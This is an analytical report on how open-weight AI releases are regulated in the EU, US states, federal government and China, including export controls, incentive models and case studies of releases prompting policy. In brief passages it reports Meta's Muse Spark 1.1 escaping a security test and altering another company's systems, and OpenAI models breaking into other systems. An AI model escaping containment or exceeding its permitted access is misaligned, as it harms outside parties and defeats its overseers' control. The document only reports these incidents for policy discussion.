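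California requires more public disclosure and less testing. Under SB 53, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They decide how much risk is acceptable, but they can be fined up to $1 million for violating their framework.

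California's law does not require a release report when a developer gives outside testers a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. The two institutes that tested Kimi K3 could therefore have received an American model's weights in advance without triggering the requirement. A broad research release such as OPT-175B is harder to classify, because the researchers were using the model for their own projects. Research access raises a similar question under the EU's AI Act, whose duties apply to supplying a model in the course of commercial activity, even free of charge.

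### What a hosted launch requires

A developer that opens a hosted model to EU customers must, if the model counts as general-purpose, keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. These duties apply regardless of how much computation went into the model. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

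California law requires a transparency report when a developer first releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. All developers must state the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much third parties were involved in them. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives in immediate danger.

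After amendments in 2026, New York's law resembles California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress could weaken both laws by temporarily overriding certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

In China, a hosted launch carries the most duties. A company offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China generally has to pass a security assessment and file its model with the authorities before launch. Reviewers look mainly at the model's outputs, including those on politics. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Özcan and colleagues found that the interim measures apply to both open and closed models but focus less on problems specific to advanced systems, such as testing for unexpected abilities.

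The measures exempt development that does not offer a service to the public in China. A Chinese company can therefore publish weights for foreign developers without filing for the download itself, although nearly all the large ones also run a public service in China and have to file for that. China has had a general AI law on its legislative agenda since 2023 but has not passed one. It could already limit foreign access through export law, because its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques since 2020. However, it would have to act before a developer published a model's weights to keep them in the country.

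### Publishing weights under the AI Act

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from two of the four basic duties: giving technical documentation to the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers outside the EU are also exempt from appointing an EU representative. The Act's definition of "open source" is narrower than everyday use because the licence must let people use, change and share the model freely, but broader because developers need not publish the training data itself. They must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

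A developer can lose the exemption by putting commercial conditions in its licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit use to research, restrict companies above a certain number of users, or require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses. The licences for Llama, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 all fail on at least one of these grounds, while MIT and Apache 2.0 qualify. On a strict reading, GLM-5.3's extra clause for the largest hosts disqualifies it too.

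A developer also must not charge for the model. Under the Act's preamble, paid support and other services can count as charging, so it is unclear whether companies like Z.ai, which give away the weights but sell hosted access to the same model, meet this condition. The guidelines suggest that optional paid services are acceptable as long as anyone can use the free weights without them.

The exemption saves very little work for a company that follows the usual order and offers hosted access before releasing the weights. On a plain reading, the exemption begins only when the weights are public, so the company must already have written the documents and is only allowed to stop keeping them. Moonshot, for example, would have needed the full documentation for K3's ten hosted days even if it had later chosen the MIT licence.

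The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties under any licence. This limit is sensible if the threshold identifies the models for which missing a danger before publication would matter most. The main amendment proposed since then, the Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025, was chiefly meant to postpone rules for high-risk uses of AI and did not change the exemption or the threshold.

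Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

Once a model's weights are public, the Commission can fine the developer and make it take down its own copy, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. A fine is also a weaker threat to a company with no office or sales in Europe. The Commission therefore has the most power over open weights before publication, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

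### Who is responsible for a modified version

Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model may become a provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines usually set the threshold at fine-tuning that uses a third of the computation used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far more than almost anyone uses for fine-tuning. Somebody who did become a provider this way would be responsible mainly for the change, not for the whole original model.

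This spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but stripping out a model's refusals takes very little computation, so a person who does it does not become responsible for the model. Other parts of the Act may still apply to what that person builds, because free AI systems must obey its bans on certain practices, its rules for high-risk uses and its duty to disclose deepfakes.

SB 53 has a similar gap. A frontier developer that substantially changes its model must publish a new report, but hobbyists who alter a copy do not have to, because they are not frontier developers.

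### The federal review and its exclusion of open weights

The federal government has no equivalent of these state laws, only a voluntary review that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The law firm Taft describes the terms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

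The White House showed companies the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the meetings, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models, with a statement that nothing in it should restrict them after release. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Axios reported in September that companies had been unable to photograph the document and were working partly from memory. The framework lacks a process for reporting incidents publicly.

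The exclusion may not be permanent. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) describes the exclusion as an exemption for American open-weight models, which might still face a review if their abilities advanced suddenly.

Open-weight models were probably left out of the review partly because anyone can remove their safeguards, so reviewing a model as shipped would reveal little about its later uses. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* gives this reason but puts more weight on the wish to encourage American competitors to the Chinese models. The ease of removing safeguards is a better reason to add worst-case fine-tuning to the review than to leave open weights out.

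*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of the inconsistency. Meta's hosted Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and this plan alone would exempt that version from the review. It is also unclear how officials would treat a hosted model whose weights are published a few weeks later. If intention counts, a developer could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights.

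Some open-weight companies would rather be included in the review. Fortune (2026) reported that they were unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The review is a poor fit for foreign releases because it depends on voluntary cooperation. The consultant Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

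### Export law: hosted access and published weights

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government used a much stronger power on closed models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

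The two sides disagreed about the reason for the order. David Sacks, a former White House official, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

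The order worked immediately, but its legal basis was doubtful. Commerce can tell a company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. It can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model probably does not release any technology, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone was not a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

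The same regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person can work back from it to the source code. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that remote access to a model is an export because customers can extract the model's abilities through distillation. The House also seems to have thought that existing law did not cover foreign remote access, since it passed a bill in January to extend export law to it. At least one company sued over the June order, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

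A file of model weights can readily be described as technology, and sending it abroad is plainly an export. But export law mostly stops applying once the developer has published the file. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software that anyone can obtain "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", expressly including software posted on public websites.

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights in early June, Commerce could have asked it to take them down, but not to switch off copies that others had already downloaded. The safeguards that ended the dispute would not have applied to those copies either.

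The exception for published software may not protect a stage in which a developer gives weights only to approved researchers, because those weights are not public. A licence that restricts redistribution could also put the exception in doubt, even if anyone can download the file. The regulation still controls some published files, including certain encryption software and files that let a machine produce a gun. Commerce could presumably add dangerous model weights to that list, which would let it take action against anyone within its jurisdiction who shared them.

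The US government once controlled weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights and, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open release would therefore have raised this threshold and freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

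A new rule could require American developers to get approval before publishing weights, but it would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. The rule would also not cover weights published by developers in China.

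Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a rule Commerce issued on 16 November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. The rule may slow the training of the next model but does not affect weights that are already public. For those, MacCarthy would use domestic law against the websites and cloud companies that most people depend on to get or run a large model. That would stop most businesses from using large models but do less about small models that people run at home.

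### Whether the rules change what developers release

The AI Act rewards openness by reducing paperwork. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study whether such a reward changes anybody's decision. They model a game between a company that develops a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it to a particular trade. Before the two start, a regulator announces how open a model must be to qualify as open-source and how much falling short will cost the developer.

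The companies first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist but leaves it with more of the cost of running the model. The developer loses fees as it opens up, though it gains some reputation and saves on hosting. Its payoff is:

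*(εω + δ(1 − ω)) × α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p*

Here ω is openness, α₀ the model's performance before the specialist's work and α₁ its performance afterwards. The developer's negotiated share of revenue is δ, its gain in reputation is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. The penalty p applies only if ω is below the regulator's threshold, θ. Comparing a nearly closed model with one that just reaches the threshold gives the penalty at which the developer is indifferent between them:

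*p = θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)*

As an invented example, suppose performance is 1 before and after, the developer's share is 0.8, and reputation and running costs are each 0.1. The developer then earns 0.7 minus the penalty if it stays closed, and 0.7 − 1.6θ if it opens to the threshold θ. It opens when the penalty exceeds 1.6θ, unless both choices lose money.

| Penalty | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
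|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Stays closed, earns 0.5 | Stays closed, earns 0.5 | Stays closed, earns 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Opens, earns 0.38 | Stays closed, earns 0.2 | Stays closed, earns 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Opens, earns 0.38 | Opens, earns 0.06 | Releases nothing |

With a low penalty, the developer pays it and nobody gets a more open model. With a high enough one, it opens exactly as far as the rule requires and no further. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, it withdraws the model. (The example ignores the specialist's improvements, which would change the figures a little but none of the nine outcomes.)

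In the full game, a rule's effect also depends on how good the model is at the start. Qiu and colleagues find that when the model is weak, some rules leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to make up for the lost fees. When the model is strong, the developer could have earned a lot by keeping it closed, so a rule that leads the developer to open it mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist. Without any rule, developers tend to keep stronger models closed.

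Under the model, the AI Act's exemption appears to have little influence on leading developers. Below 10^25 operations, the "penalty" is the cost of some extra documentation, which is small compared with the revenue Moonshot hopes to collect from companies that host K3. Above 10^25, a developer has the same duties whether or not it opens its AI model, so the law gives it no reason to do so. The federal review gives developers of very capable models a reason to publish the weights, the opposite of what a safety regulator would want, because publishing lets them avoid a 30-day wait. This incentive is small, since the review is voluntary and a developer may value government approval more than the month saved.

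The game has no rival developers, although competition was one of the main reasons companies gave for opening or closing their models. In the game, more openness is generally good, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety. A penalty that leads a company to open a harmless model could also lead it to open a dangerous one, unless the law, like the AI Act, removes the reward for openness above some level of risk.

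## Whether releases lead to regulation

Few current rules mention a particular model, but a striking release often prompts discussion of new rules. Some people think the way a developer releases a model reveals the developer's intentions. Others think a release gives regulators evidence about what is coming, or that it causes new rules. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a careless release can still give regulators a useful warning, and they can act on it without passing a law.

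### When a delay is costly enough to believe

Any developer can say that it cares about safety. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines which statements and actions deserve belief. It points to costly signals, which are statements or actions that would make the sender lose money, reputation or political support if it broke its word. These signals are more believable because someone who is bluffing will usually be unwilling to risk that loss.

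CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost. The table applies them to open-weight models.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks a public promise | Naming in advance the test result that would stop a release |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever happens next | Paying for a worst-case fine-tuning test |
| Instalment cost | Gradually, for as long as it keeps the commitment | Keeping weights private for months while customers ask for them |
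| Reducible cost | At the start, though it may earn the money back | Designing a model whose workings outsiders can inspect |

One of the report's case studies compares OpenAI, which published a long account of GPT-4's risks when it launched the model in 2023, with Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. CSET counted the delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic gave up revenue it could not recover. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped govern. CSET's judgement still depends on how much revenue Anthropic lost, which outsiders cannot know.

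A delay costs a careless developer as much in lost sales as a careful one, but the careful developer gets something for its money, such as test results it wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay costs either developer $5 million in sales, that the careful one values what it learns at $3 million a week, and that a reputation for caution is worth $20 million to both. In millions of dollars, a delay of *n* weeks then brings:

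*careless developer: 20 − 5n*

*careful developer: 20 − 5n + 3n = 20 − 2n*

The careless developer profits from any delay shorter than four weeks, and the careful one from any delay shorter than ten. A delay of between four and ten weeks would therefore be credible evidence of care, since only a careful developer would choose it. A two-week delay would not be, because a careless developer could also wait two weeks and still gain $10 million.

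Nobody outside the companies knows how much it cost OpenAI to delay gpt-oss by 25 days for safety, or Z.ai to withhold GLM-5.3 for two weeks. But outsiders can often tell when a restricted stage costs almost nothing. OpenAI had no language model on sale in 2019, so it lost little revenue by withholding GPT-2, and it got a great deal of press. Meta did not sell access to OPT either. Moonshot earned money from Kimi K3's hosted stage, at least until it ran short of processors. A delay is most convincing when customers are waiting, a rival is about to release something similar, and the developer has nothing else to finish.

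A safety promise is weak if the penalty for breaking it is small. The Next Web reports that Anthropic replaced its safety commitments in early 2026 with a promise only to match its competitors' efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April the company nevertheless announced that Mythos was too powerful for public release. It had dropped its commitments with little penalty, then gave up sales when they no longer required it to. Withholding the model was better evidence of its intentions than the commitments had been, though publicity from the announcement offset some of the lost sales.

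Costly signals can influence competitors as well as regulators. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes safe development as a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot sustain better practices alone. If one company visibly makes sacrifices for safety, others may expect it to continue and take the same risk themselves. This could help when two developers each publish because they expect the other to.

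Even a convincing signal is evidence only about the developer. A sincere developer can misjudge its model, so a regulator also needs evidence about the model itself.

### NTIA's procedure for learning from releases

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered the previous October. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* weighs whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the models and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. Restrictions could include compulsory staged release, in which the developer would widen access as it studied the effects.

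NTIA chose monitoring. NTIA's *Recommendations* divides the work into three steps.

1. Collect evidence. For each risk, officials choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses. They also test the strongest closed models, whose abilities are a good guide to what open-weight models will be able to do later.
2. Evaluate the evidence. Officials compare the indicators with the thresholds and measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's name for the capability lag between closed and open-weight models.
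3. Act if a threshold has been crossed and the marginal risk substantially outweighs the benefit. The response could be a ban on publishing certain weights, a rule that allows only hosted access, or a measure further along, such as control of the physical materials that an attacker would need.

For hacking, the indicator could be how often a model completes the simulated network attack that AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3. In July 2026 the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and K3 in one. An official who had set the threshold at five in ten, for example, would have known that only closed models had passed it.

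The official would also have to allow for the time it takes to make a rule. If the lag is six months and a rule takes nine, work on the rule has to begin three months before a closed model becomes dangerous. The threshold must therefore be lower than the level officials fear. A shorter lag or slower rulemaking would require an even lower threshold, which would cause more false alarms.

NTIA advised against immediate restrictions because it found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify them, though it also found too little evidence to rule them out permanently. It argued that a ban would prevent much of the research that could settle the question. It also raised the practical objections that other countries might not restrict their own developers and that, according to some commenters, the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

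A poorly designed restriction could also miss models it was meant to cover. Biden's order defined the models of concern partly by size, as those with at least tens of billions of weights. People use far smaller models to make sexual images of real people. By the time NTIA published its report, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which was too small to meet the definition, outscored the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests.

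The argument for gathering evidence first is persuasive for harms that appear gradually but weaker for a sudden jump in ability, because some of the evidence arrives only after an irreversible release. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model. It also admitted that the government lacked the staff and skills to monitor or respond to many of the risks, so its recommendation depended on capacity that did not yet exist.

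### What became of the procedure

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, six months after NTIA reported, but some of the evidence-gathering continued. The US AI Safety Institute, which NTIA expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI now measures how far Chinese open-weight models trail American closed ones, which is close to what NTIA had in mind, the time between closed models gaining a capability and open models matching it.

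Evidence about what open-weight models can do is not tied to any set government response. CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models describe the models' abilities but do not name a level at which the government would intervene. The federal review of 2026 does have a threshold, based on a classified hacking test, but it excludes open-weight models. Officials can therefore see an open-weight model approaching a dangerous level without having decided how they would respond.

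CAISI's position is also insecure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Until Congress passes this or a similar bill, an administration can shrink or redirect the centre largely as it chooses. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan gave NTIA a different task, which was to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

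*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US bond yields fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Releases evidently change investors' expectations about the economy. But the study was not designed to test whether investors expected new regulation, and bond yields cannot show this.

### Testing whether a release caused a rule

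A rule that follows a release may have already been planned. Checking whether the official work began after the release, whether official texts cite the release, what else could explain those texts, and what governments finally adopted can help show whether the release led to the rule. Even if the work began after the release and official texts cite it, the release may have led only to a letter, not a rule.

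| Release | Early official reaction | Time between them | What governments adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | House hearing on deepfakes | 4 months | A required report on foreign deepfakes |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Letter from Representative Eshoo | 1 month | No limit on the model |
| LLaMA leak, March 2023 | Letter from two senators | 3 months | A federal consultation on open weights |
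| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Texas ban on state devices | 11 days | Limits on government use; support for American open models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Renewed talk of restricting Chinese models | 4 days | No restriction on the model by early December |

Officials have started to react in days instead of months. The measures they adopt have changed much less.

### GPT-2

Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI on 11 February 2019, three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so the model cannot have caused it. In June, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, testified at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes. A more obvious reason for the hearing than GPT-2 was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that had spread widely in May. Somebody had slowed the video down to make her sound drunk, which required only ordinary editing software.

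That December, Congress required intelligence officials to report on how foreign governments could use deepfakes. It probably would have done so even without GPT-2. OpenAI's staged release gave other developers an example to copy, but it did not lead to any rule about publishing weights.

### Stable Diffusion and Eshoo's letter

The link between Stable Diffusion and the official reaction is much clearer. In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the president's national security adviser and the head of the White House science office about what she called an "unsafe release". She cited violent pictures of Asian women and pornography that appeared to show real people. She pointed out that users could easily get round the model's filter, and that nobody could know how many illegal images people were making at home. She asked the officials to consider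 export controls on this model and similar ones.

Eshoo's timing and her explicit complaint show that the release caused the letter. According to DataGuidance, she referred to Stable Diffusion again in October, when she asked the same two offices to address the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. Her first letter drew criticism, including the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022).

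The government did not put export controls on image models. Within weeks of the letter, it published a non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" on 4 October and strict export rules for advanced chips on 7 October, but both had been in preparation long before August. The chip rules concerned China's access to computing power and would not have restricted an image generator from London.

Congress eventually dealt with one of the harms Eshoo described. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Its sponsors spoke mainly of teenage victims, and it places no duty on the developers of models used to make such images.

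Eshoo wanted action on one release but did not become a general opponent of open models. In 2024 she was among eight California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of large models, partly because of its possible effects on open-source developers. She also co-wrote a further letter on the bill to the speaker of the state assembly, which House Science Committee Democrats published.

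### The LLaMA leak and Biden's order

In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak three months earlier. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks and argued that it should have expected the model to spread. As an example of weak safeguards, they said LLaMA had written a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, a request ChatGPT refused.

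Despite the letter, Meta released the Llama 2 weights for commercial use six weeks later. In September the two senators proposed a licensing system for developers of powerful models, but Congress did not adopt it.

Other senators raised similar concerns without mentioning the leak. After leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, Sen. Mark Warner complained in letters published by his office that the commitments did not cover less capable models. He argued that the growing number of powerful open-source models would benefit from similar commitments before release, and added that the responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

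Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. One section described "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" from models whose weights are widely available. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report, which led to NTIA's work. The order did not name LLaMA, Llama 2 or Meta.

ChatGPT's success and the arrival of GPT-4 explain most of the October 2023 executive order on AI, which also covered subjects from civil rights to immigration. The LLaMA leak is a plausible reason for the order's section on open weights, since it had shown how badly a research-only release could fail. But Meta deliberately released Llama 2's weights in July, and by October many developers were publishing theirs, so officials would have had to consider the subject even without the leak. The order called for an inquiry into open weights, which recommended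 against restrictions.

### DeepSeek R1 and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, as he had promised during his campaign. On 23 January he ordered his staff to write an AI action plan within 180 days. Most of Washington noticed R1 only on 27 January, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called the model a wake-up call that day, but he had already ordered the plan.

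R1 could still have affected the plan as it was drafted over the next six months. OpenAI, for instance, told the officials drafting it in March that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrowing. When the plan appeared in July, it called for leading American open models and for better access to computing power for start-ups and universities. It also asked CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and security risks. The plan discussed Chinese AI in general and did not single out R1.

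Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation and included supporters of open models, so they might have recommended much of this anyway. R1 probably made the case more urgent by showing that a Chinese company could lead in open weights. If so, it pushed policy towards more releases.

Restrictions on DeepSeek itself applied mainly to governments' own use. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These bans responded mostly to worries about DeepSeek's app, which, unlike a downloaded copy of R1, sent users' data to China. The clearest case of a binding rule that names the developer of an open-weight model came in December 2025, when Congress used its annual defence law to make the Defense Department remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

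Some officials wanted to go much further in 2025, according to an Axios report relayed by 凤凰网. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required a licence for dealings with them. The White House considered allowing companies to use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. That summer, Commerce circulated a draft rule against Chinese open-weight models under its supply-chain powers, but officials who feared it would stifle innovation stopped it.

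### Kimi K3 and the restrictions Washington considered

K3 launched on 16 July 2026 (US time). On 20 July, a week before its weights came out, Axios reported that the model had revived efforts to ban Chinese AI models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) noted that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on weights that anyone could download. Officials were also discussing milder measures. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) mentions limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage companies from using the models without banning them.

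The timing and the reports' explicit references to K3 suggest that the model changed the discussion. But the proposals were a year old, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who favoured open competition, had left, which may also have affected the discussion. 凤凰网 quotes a source who said that a leading AI laboratory or one of its allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. At that rate, a proposal is likely to be in circulation whenever a notable model comes out.

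After Moonshot published the weights, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that hardware from Alibaba and Huawei could already run the model. American control over chips would therefore not necessarily stop people abroad from using it. In August, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argued against both a ban and inaction.

The House bill that followed was mostly about competition. It would require the Commerce Department to find out what keeps companies from using American open models and develop policies to help them. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 27 August, one month after the weights came out. The bill passed a subcommittee on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

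Commerce would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries and publish the results. The assessments would cover the security of Americans' data, censorship, safeguards and possible help with weapons, and compare the models' cost and performance with those of American models. This resembles the evidence-gathering NTIA recommended, but without thresholds. Evans's announcement describes the threat from China in general and does not mention K3. It lists no ban and no requirement that American developers test their models before publishing weights.

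The bill's slow progress is weak evidence about open weights in particular, because Congress had trouble passing AI laws of any kind. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September.

In November the administration was considering another mild measure, which would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carries a Reuters report that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The rule would affect Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Qwen. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Its three sources said the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

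### The House report of November 2026

Two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. According to the *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committees began their investigation in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. K3 was released three months later, so it cannot have prompted the investigation, but it and several other later models could have added to the committees' concern.

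The House Homeland Security Committee sets out five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities taken from American models, and American firms help to supply the training data.
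- Chinese developers publish weights as part of a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent, and have begun to charge for them.
- The risks are growing, and Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

The finding about companies' motives is well supported, because the committees questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash and read internal records. But evidence from three companies cannot show how common the practice is across the economy, and the committees say much of it is hard to see. The claim about undetected behaviour is even harder to judge, because finding nothing in a test neither confirms nor refutes it.

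The chairmen compared the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. That experience explains the chairmen's urgency better than any single model release does, because they were trying to act earlier than Congress had with the equipment.

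*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve recommendations from the committees. They include an American open-weight programme, systematic tests of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product. They would also bar Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These would be real restrictions, but most private companies could still use the models.

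On the day the report came out, the chairmen asked Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Trump had just returned from a friendly meeting with President Xi Jinping. A ban would have risked that relationship and taken cheap models away from American companies.

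China could act before Washington does. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A Chinese restriction would avoid Washington's main difficulty, because Beijing can stop a Chinese developer before it releases the weights.

### Why closed models drew stronger measures

The toughest American actions of 2026 concerned models whose weights were not public. Trump issued his order on voluntary testing in June, six weeks before K3 was released. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift towards ad hoc control in which Anthropic's models were central, and notes that lobbying reportedly cut the review from 90 days to 30. Later in June, an export order made Anthropic switch off two models.

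In July a House bill proposed giving the government power to shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, traces the bill to the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into other systems. Her report appeared on 23 July, the day AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3. The bill and the assessment concerned similar dangers, but a shutdown order could work on OpenAI's computers and not on downloaded copies of K3.

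This difference probably explains much of the pattern. Once a foreign developer has published weights, officials can target only the people and organizations they can reach, such as their own agencies, contractors and domestic companies. A weak response to an open release is therefore poor evidence that officials think the model is safe.

Staged release gives governments time to act before a model's weights are public, if they have prepared. The US government had about ten days between the launch of Moonshot's K3 and the release of its weights, far too little to draft and agree on a rule. It could have used those days to press Moonshot to delay the weights or to warn companies that run exposed systems, but only if officials had already decided which test results would call for either step.

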